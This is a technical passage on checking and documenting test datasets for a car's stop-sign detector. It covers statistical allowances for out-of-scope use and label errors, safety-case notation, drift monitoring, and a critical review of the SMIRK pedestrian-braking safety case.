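
In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explained why the matched images were harder. They used an analogy with two piles of coins, one of trick coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and picks the fair coins that landed heads each time. These coins match the trick coins on this measure, but they are still fair and matched only by chance.

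Ten workers likewise give only a rough estimate of how recognisable a photograph is. The original ImageNet images had passed a strict selection, whereas the new candidates were mostly less recognisable. A new photograph's high score was therefore more likely to be due to luck. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this, they could not explain 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop. That remainder may come from other differences between the images or from tuning.

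A team replacing an exposed test dataset might choose new photographs to match the old ones, using an annotator's rough estimate of how much of each traffic sign is hidden. The new signs may then be harder or easier to recognise than the estimates suggest. To check, the team can ask new annotators to rate the chosen images again. If the team instead takes a new random sample of real driving, it doesn't need to match the old dataset, which was only a substitute for such a sample.

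### Use outside the intended conditions

Cars will sometimes use the component outside its intended conditions, for example in France or after Germany has redesigned its signs. Kläs and colleagues derive their allowance for this by splitting the probability of a miss. If p is the probability that an input is outside the conditions, then

P(miss) = P(miss | inside) × (1 − p) + P(miss | outside) × p.

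Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the conditions, so they assume the worst and set P(miss | outside) to 1. For the total to stay within 0.002, the failure rate inside the conditions can be at most

(0.002 − p) / (1 − p).

With p = 0.0005, this is 0.0015 / 0.9995 ≈ 0.0015, which gives the limit of 106 misses mentioned earlier. If one label in 1,000 may also be wrong, only 0.0005 remains, which allows 25 misses.

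The value of p comes from expert judgement and from records of where the fleet has driven, the images it has recorded and how often signs have changed. It is the weakest number in the calculation, since nobody can check whether 99.99% confidence in an expert's estimate is justified. Kläs and colleagues ask only that the estimate be pessimistic enough.

They also let p grow over time, which in effect gives the test result an expiry date. Suppose a component missed 64 signs, which puts its failure rate at 0.001 at most, and its labels are perfect. It meets the target as long as p is no more than about 0.001. If p starts at 0.0005 and rises by 0.0001 a year, the result remains valid for five years.

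### Which detectors earn credit

A program in the car could detect unfamiliar inputs and warn the driver. Kläs and colleagues recommend such detectors as a last line of defence but decline to quantify how well they work. Developers can measure how often a detector raises a false alarm, because they have plenty of images from inside the conditions of use. Measuring how often it misses unfamiliar inputs would require a representative sample from outside those conditions, which they don't have. For example, a detector that flags 99% of photographs from France may flag none of the redesigned signs.

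The component's own confidence cannot replace a test of whether the data still match. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) cites research showing that the probabilities a deep network outputs do not fully reflect its uncertainty, so they cannot guarantee a warning before a failure.

A GPS check is different because it targets one known cause. If half of all out-of-scope use happens abroad and GPS detects at least 99% of that, the check catches at least 0.5 × 0.99 = 49.5% of all out-of-scope use. The uncaught part of p falls from 0.0005 to about 0.00025, which raises the permitted failure rate in the test from 0.0015 to about 0.00175, or from 106 misses to about 127. This higher limit is justified only if the car responds safely when the check detects out-of-scope use, for example by handing over to the driver in time.

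Warnings about failures inside the conditions of use can also count towards meeting the overall target, because their detection rate can be measured on real failures from the test. In the example of Kläs and colleagues, a warning system catches 85 of about 200 misses, which supports a detection rate of at least 30% at the chosen confidence level. Together with the GPS check, this raises the permitted failure rate in the test to 0.0025, above the overall target of 0.002.

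### When a change voids the test result

A failure probability holds only for a stated pattern of use, which Dong and colleagues call the operational profile. They propose continuously monitoring the key quantities behind the safety argument. The team also needs to decide in advance which changes will mean it can no longer rely on the old result.

| What has changed | What happens to the test result |
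|---|---|
| A well-tested condition, such as night, has become more common | Reweight it; void if the new upper bound exceeds the target |
| A condition with hardly any test images, such as fog, has appeared | Count its share as out-of-scope use; void if the allowance is too small |
| The car has a new camera, so every image differs | Void until the component passes on images from the new camera |
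| A new rule has changed the right answers | Void until people have relabelled the images and rescored the component |
| Stop signs are rarer but look the same | The miss rate stands; recalculate the misses per 1,000 kilometres |

An alarm from MMD or a classifier should start an investigation with a deadline. It should not void the test result by itself, because the change may be harmless, as with the leaning sixes. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the images that look most unlike the test data and checking the component's accuracy on them. These are extreme cases, though, so a random sample of the unfamiliar images gives a fairer estimate of accuracy.

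For example, 2% of the images from use might look unfamiliar. If the component misses 5 of 500 signs in a random sample of these images, its failure rate on them is at most about 2.1% at 95% confidence. The unfamiliar images then add at most 0.02 × 2.1% ≈ 0.04 percentage points to the overall failure rate. A component whose failure rate is at least that far below 0.2% can stay in service while the team collects more images.

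The old result may no longer hold even if no test raises an alarm, because the tests miss small changes and, without labels, cannot detect any change in how the images relate to their labels. The team should therefore also label a random sample of stop signs from use at regular intervals, choosing the signs from a map so that the sample includes ones the component missed. With 10,000 independent images, a component exactly at the target miss rate of 0.002 would miss about 20 signs, and would miss 29 or more only about 3% of the time. If the component misses 29 or more, the team should stop relying on the old result, even if no test has found a difference between the images.

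## Documenting the checks in a safety argument

To decide whether an old test result still holds, a team needs to be able to find out what the result depended on. The safety board needs the same information before approval, because its members did not take the photographs, check the labels or run the component. A safety argument lets them trace a result to its evidence and see where it rests on assumptions.

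### Claims, strategies and evidence

Paterson and colleagues draw their arguments as trees in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a published standard. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "The component misses at most 0.2% of stop signs". A strategy describes how the team splits a claim into subclaims. Context specifies what the words refer to, such as which version of the component is meant. An assumption is a statement the team relies on without proving in this argument. Each branch ends in evidence, such as a test report.

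For the stop-sign component, the top claim of the branch on test data could be: "The test dataset is sound enough to show a failure rate of at most 0.002, after deductions for its remaining faults." The context is version 7 of the component and version 3 of the dataset, which has 100,000 images, each from a different junction on the road authority's list. The strategy is to argue separately for the three properties that Kläs and colleagues require of test data.

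| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The developers did not use the images to train or tune the component | No junction appears in both the training and test data; a similarity search found no near-copies; the access log shows one scoring run | The GPS positions are accurate, and nobody used the files without an entry in the log |
| The images match the conditions of use | The share of night images is within 2 percentage points of the share in use, and the other features meet similar limits | The traffic survey behind these shares still describes how people drive |
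| At most one label in 1,000 is wrong | Auditors checked 9,900 random images and found no faults | The auditors notice practically every fault |

An outsider can check each row by asking whether the subclaim follows if the evidence and the assumption are both true. The assumptions deserve the most attention. For example, if the auditors notice only 80% of faults, 9,900 clean images are too few to support the third subclaim.

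AMLAS, the assurance method used by Paterson and colleagues, divides the data branch differently. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out claims that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and applies all four to the training and test data together. Evidence that the developers had not seen the test data belongs to a separate branch on verifying the model, so an assessor who reads only the data branch could overlook leakage.

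An argument can be bad even when its tree is well organised. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, point out that GSN shows how an argument is built but offers little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough. They add that developers sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made. The method they use, Assurance 2.0, also puts counterarguments, called "defeaters", into the tree. A defeater for the third subclaim would be "The auditors overlook the same small signs as the annotators". The team then has to refute it, perhaps by giving the auditors later frames in which the car is closer to the signs, or openly accept it as a remaining risk. According to *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), researchers have also tried using language models to write assurance cases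 or look for defeaters.

### Two lines of argument

Kläs and colleagues split the safety argument for a learned component into two lines. In the first, the developer argues that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), meaning that any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. In the second, the developer argues that the component meets its failure-rate target.

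Each line of argument needs different evidence about the same dataset. If a program flags suspect labels and reviewers correct them, this supports the first line because it removes faults, but it does not support the second because the number of remaining faults is still unknown. A random audit supports the second line without improving the dataset much. Kläs and colleagues assign building and repairing data and models to the first line, and specifying, testing and operating the component to the second.

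Neither line of argument is enough by itself. A team might do everything practicable and still be left with so many wrong labels that no component could pass. The target might also be too loose. Kläs and colleagues give the example of an extra warning for drivers in a situation whose small risk people have always accepted. A warning that often fails to appear may still be better than none, so the component could meet its target even if the developer had ignored faults that a day's work would remove. To satisfy the first line of argument, the developer would have to remove those faults.

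### Adding up the allowances

In the second line, the developer deducts an allowance from the target for each known weakness in the evidence. With a target of 0.002, an out-of-scope probability of 0.0005 and a label-fault rate of 0.001, the highest failure rate that the test may leave open is

(0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005) − 0.001 ≈ 0.0005.

| Allowances made | Upper bound the test has to show | Misses allowed in 100,000 images |
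|---|---|---|
| Chance in drawing the images | 0.0020 | 149 |
| Also use outside the intended conditions | 0.0015 | 106 |
| Also wrong labels | 0.0005 | 25 |

Twenty-five misses give a measured miss rate of 0.00025, so the component's miss rate in the test can be at most one-eighth of what the target seems to allow. A component that misses one sign in 5,000 would pass about 89% of the time.

Developers can win back some of this room with safeguards in the car. In the example of Kläs and colleagues, the GPS check and the failure warnings raise the permitted rate from 0.0005 to 0.0015. However, their calculation also credits the warnings with catching 30% of the misses that wrong labels hide, although the testers measured the 30% on misses that the test had counted. A small, half-hidden sign that the annotator and the component both overlooked may well trigger no warning. If the warnings catch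 none of the hidden misses, the permitted rate is

(0.002 − 0.00025 − 0.001) / 0.70 ≈ 0.0011,

which allows about 70 misses instead of 106. An argument that uses the higher figure should state the extra assumption.

The developer also has to divide the permitted probability of error among the statistical bounds from the test, the label audit and the measured warning rate. The out-of-scope probability is an expert estimate, so it belongs in the argument as an assumption.

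### Faults that have no accepted number

Kläs and colleagues calculate an allowance only for wrong labels. They leave biased and incomplete datasets to later work, and they give no credit to programs that claim to recognise any unfamiliar input. They reviewed earlier safety arguments and found none that estimated how faults in the data change the measured failure rate. Earlier writers either assumed the dataset was suitable or asked developers to document its shortcomings.

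Leaving such a fault out of the calculation has the same effect as entering zero. The better option depends on the fault. If the developer is unsure how common a condition is, they can calculate the failure rate for a range of shares and claim only what holds at the pessimistic end. If a condition is missing from the test dataset, they can add its share of use to the out-of-scope allowance, as if the component failed every time the condition occurred.

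This worst-case method can quickly use up the allowance for failures seen in the test. Suppose a similarity search may have overlooked 50 test images with near-copies in the training data. If the team assumes that the component would have missed all 50 signs without the copies, it has to deduct another 0.0005, which leaves no allowance. Hardly any team has the evidence to assume a smaller effect. It is more practical to keep whole junctions out of the training data, so that the argument relies on the split instead of on an estimate of leakage.

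For some faults, the team will be unable to give either a range or a worst case. It then has to narrow its claim, for example to dry roads, or list the fault as an open assumption that the safety board explicitly accepts.

### Recording the checks in notebooks

Data scientists usually carry out these checks, but safety engineers write the argument, often with specialised software that data scientists don't know. Jöckel and colleagues developed a framework called pyAC to connect the two groups' work. It uses Python and Jupyter notebooks, which hold explanations, code and results in one document.

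In pyAC, a claim is either split into subclaims or linked to evidence. A measure is a way of providing evidence, such as "find and revise incorrect labels". A blueprint is a step-by-step procedure, with code, for carrying out a measure. One measure can have several blueprints. Once someone applies a blueprint to a dataset, the completed notebook becomes the evidence. It records the versions of the data and the model, and includes a written conclusion about what the result contributes to the claim. The team can export the notebook as a web page or PDF and attach it to the argument in the safety engineers' software.

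An assessor who opens the notebook can see the settings and rerun the code. If the team later changes the dataset, the stored version number shows that the evidence refers to the earlier version.

Jöckel and colleagues demonstrate the blueprint on photographs of traffic signs. The claim belongs to the first line of argument, that label faults are as few as reasonably practicable. The blueprint uses confident learning to flag suspect labels, which a person then checks. The demonstration shows that a claim, a procedure and its results can be kept together in tools that data scientists already use, but it covers only one of the three properties of test data. The paper does not report how many wrong labels the reviewers found or how many remained, and it includes no trial with data scientists or outside assessors. A rerun cannot reproduce a person's judgement, so the team has to store each reviewer's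 answers as well as the code.

### The SMIRK safety case

SMIRK is a research system that brakes for pedestrians, and its safety case is one of the few that outsiders can read in full. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes how Swedish researchers and companies built both over two years. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. When its radar reports an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A filter then rejects objects that look unlike the training data, so the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone. SMIRK's use is deliberately limited to country roads in clear daylight, speeds of at most 70 km/h, and scenes with no more than one pedestrian.

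The team followed AMLAS, which requires 34 documents and other items. The ones about data are the data requirements, a report that justifies them, three datasets (for development, internal testing and final verification), a data generation log, the validation results and the written argument. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to justify every discrepancy between the data and the requirements.

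Borg and colleagues list 20 data requirements. For example, the images must show pedestrians at distances from 10 to 100 metres, and the labelled box around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. To justify the requirements, reviewers from the partner organisations each read the document with a checklist, discussed their findings in a meeting and later confirmed the corrections.

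According to the data generation log, scripts moved eight human figures through 616 scenes each, and five simple shapes, such as a cone and a cube, through 20 scenes each. No figure or shape appears in more than one of the three datasets, so the detector is never tested on one it was trained on. Anyone with the simulator can rerun the scripts.

The validation results follow the four qualities in AMLAS. The team checked relevance by reviewing the code, and completeness by plotting the distances, positions and sizes of the pedestrians. To check balance, it compared the simulated pedestrians with Swedish accident statistics, where men make up 57% of the pedestrians killed, compared with half of the simulated ones. To check accuracy, it relied on the simulator's record of where every pedestrian is and looked at a sample of unstated size. Even so, the labelled box in one image was much larger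 than the visible part of the pedestrian, probably because of a single visible pixel, and the detector's sensible box counted as an error.

Engineers who had not helped to develop the model then ran the final test on 208,884 verification images.

| Requirement | Limit as written | Detector alone | Detector with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m, as a share of images | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
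| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with more than one miss, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but neither version meets all four of these as written. The detector alone reports too many false pedestrians, and with the filter it misses pedestrians in too many sequences. The paper's results tables use a limit of 3% for the sequences instead of 1%, without explaining the change.

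The average miss rate also hides a higher rate for one subgroup. The verification data include three human figures, a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Adding the filter caused 2,762 more misses, all within 50 metres of the car, and 2,546 of them were of the construction worker. The three figures moved through the same scenes, so he should appear within 50 metres in about 29,000 images. SMIRK therefore missed him in roughly 9% of those images, above the limit of 7%, although the average was 3.2%. The filter probably treated him as an anomaly because the men in the development data wore only casual or business clothes.

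Borg and colleagues examine the results for children separately but do not discuss the construction worker. In the test of the complete system, SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, including the four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23.

Borg and colleagues concede many other weaknesses. The simulated scenes contain only scripted objects and hardly vary apart from the clouds, so the examples without pedestrians are much less diverse than real roads. All pedestrians have the same radar signature. The filter is unreliable at close range, so it is switched off within 10 metres. With the filter, SMIRK missed 22% of pedestrians who were partly outside the picture. The partner companies feared legal liability, so the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what. Borg and colleagues admit this threatens the validity of their work, and it would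 be a serious gap in a safety case for a real car. They also say they have not systematically analysed how their safety case would carry over to a real car.

The number of images is a misleading measure of the strength of the evidence. The 202,712 verification images with a pedestrian come from 1,848 scenes, or about 110 frames per scene, and show only three pedestrian figures, so they are weak evidence about how SMIRK would treat a fourth. Outsiders can work this out only because Borg and colleagues published the requirements, scripts, data and results.

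### What the record has to contain

The table lists the minimum for the stop-sign component, with invented entries.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Source and version of the data | Dataset version 3; photographs from listed junctions, taken from March to November with camera model B |
| Labelling instructions | Version 2, with the rule for half-hidden signs; names of the annotators |
| Each check, with its threshold and result | Label audit: limit 0.001, set on 3 February; no faults in 9,900 images |
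| Exclusions | 60 images with copying errors, among them 5 that the component missed; file names and reasons attached |
| Corrections | 40 labels changed from "stop sign" to "no stop sign", among them 2 that had counted as misses |
| Failure rates before and after | 31 misses in 100,000 images before; 24 in 99,900 after; limit 25 |
| Reviewers | Names, employers, and whether they had seen the component's results |

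In this example the component passes only after the exclusions and corrections. That can be legitimate, but the safety board should look at those seven images first. The record also needs to include the log of every use of the test dataset, and each allowance with its source.

Many dataset makers already publish a shorter document of this kind. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, first released in 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with answers to a standard set of questions, as electronic components come with data sheets. The questions cover why and how people collected the data, what it contains, how they cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for and who maintains it.

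A datasheet can supply the first two rows of the table and part of the exclusions and corrections. One of its questions is about errors and noise in the data, but "some labels may be wrong" is an acceptable answer. A datasheet describes a dataset for any future user, so it cannot contain thresholds that depend on a particular hazard, or the failure rate of a component that may not exist yet.

### Signs of a weak record

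An assessor has no time to repeat every check but can compare the documents with each other in only a few hours. Comparing the requirements with the results tables reveals the changed limit in the SMIRK results. A similar comparison shows that Borg and colleagues list 20 data requirements but include only 19 in their table linking data requirements to safety requirements. The missing one requires images both with and without pedestrians, and the lack of varied images without pedestrians is one of the weaknesses they concede.

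A reviewer can find other faults with simple arithmetic. One SMIRK table gives 2,972 misses within 50 metres and two others give 2,927. The detector alone found 86,847 pedestrians within that range and missed 165, for a total of 87,012. With the filter, SMIRK found 84,085, so the correct number of misses is 2,927. The difference is harmless here, but it shows that someone copied figures by hand.

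Percentages need a clear denominator. The 96.1% figure for correct detections is a share of all images within 80 metres, including those without a pedestrian. The detector alone found the pedestrian in 99.9% of the images that contained one. Here the published figure understates the detection rate, but the same ambiguity could hide a high miss rate in a dataset where few images contain a stop sign.

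Checks without numbers are another warning sign. In the illustrative safety case by Paterson and colleagues, the evidence for accurate labels is that the annotators had training and that someone checked a random sample. The evidence doesn't include the sample size, the number of faults found or an acceptable limit. The same example requires equal numbers of images for every road sign in the British Highway Code. Some signs warning of wildlife were too rare, so the developers merged them into a single class and called the dataset balanced. Merging may be sensible, but the dataset does not meet the requirement as written, and the developers should record that. This safety case is only an example in a paper about method, but real records can fail in the same ways.

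The record should also include dates and names. An assessor should be suspicious if the team set a threshold after first scoring the model, if every exclusion removed a case the model had missed, or if the only reviewer also trained the model. A record in which every check passed the first time may be incomplete, since even careful teams find some faults in 100,000 images.

After these comparisons, the assessor can trace a few items through the records. For example, they might choose 20 images at random, including some that the component missed, and ask for each image's original file, the annotators' answers, any correction and the component's output. If the team cannot produce these within a day or two, the summary figures are probably unreliable too.

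### Which changes require new checks

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying the system and model versions in the top claim and listing in the record which changes require a new validation. Most changes affect only some of the checks.

| Change | Repeat | Still valid |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the component, same training data | Scoring, with a new entry in the log | Label audit, coverage, leakage search |
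| More training data | Leakage search, scoring | Label audit, coverage |
| More test images | All checks on the new images, label audit of the whole dataset, scoring | Leakage search for the old images |
| New labelling instructions | Labelling, label audit, scoring | Coverage, leakage search |
| Wider conditions of use, such as driving in Austria | Coverage, weights, out-of-scope allowance, scoring | Leakage search and label audit for the old images |
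| New version of a checking program | The program's checks on the stored files | Everything else, if it flags the same items |

A stricter target can invalidate the argument even if the data and the component stay the same. If the safety board lowers the target from 0.002 to 0.001, the allowances of 0.0005 for out-of-scope use and 0.001 for wrong labels add up to more than the target, and no component can pass. To reduce the label allowance to 0.00025, the team would have to audit about 37,000 images without finding a fault. That would leave 0.00025 for failures seen in the test, which would allow at most 8 misses in 100,000 images.
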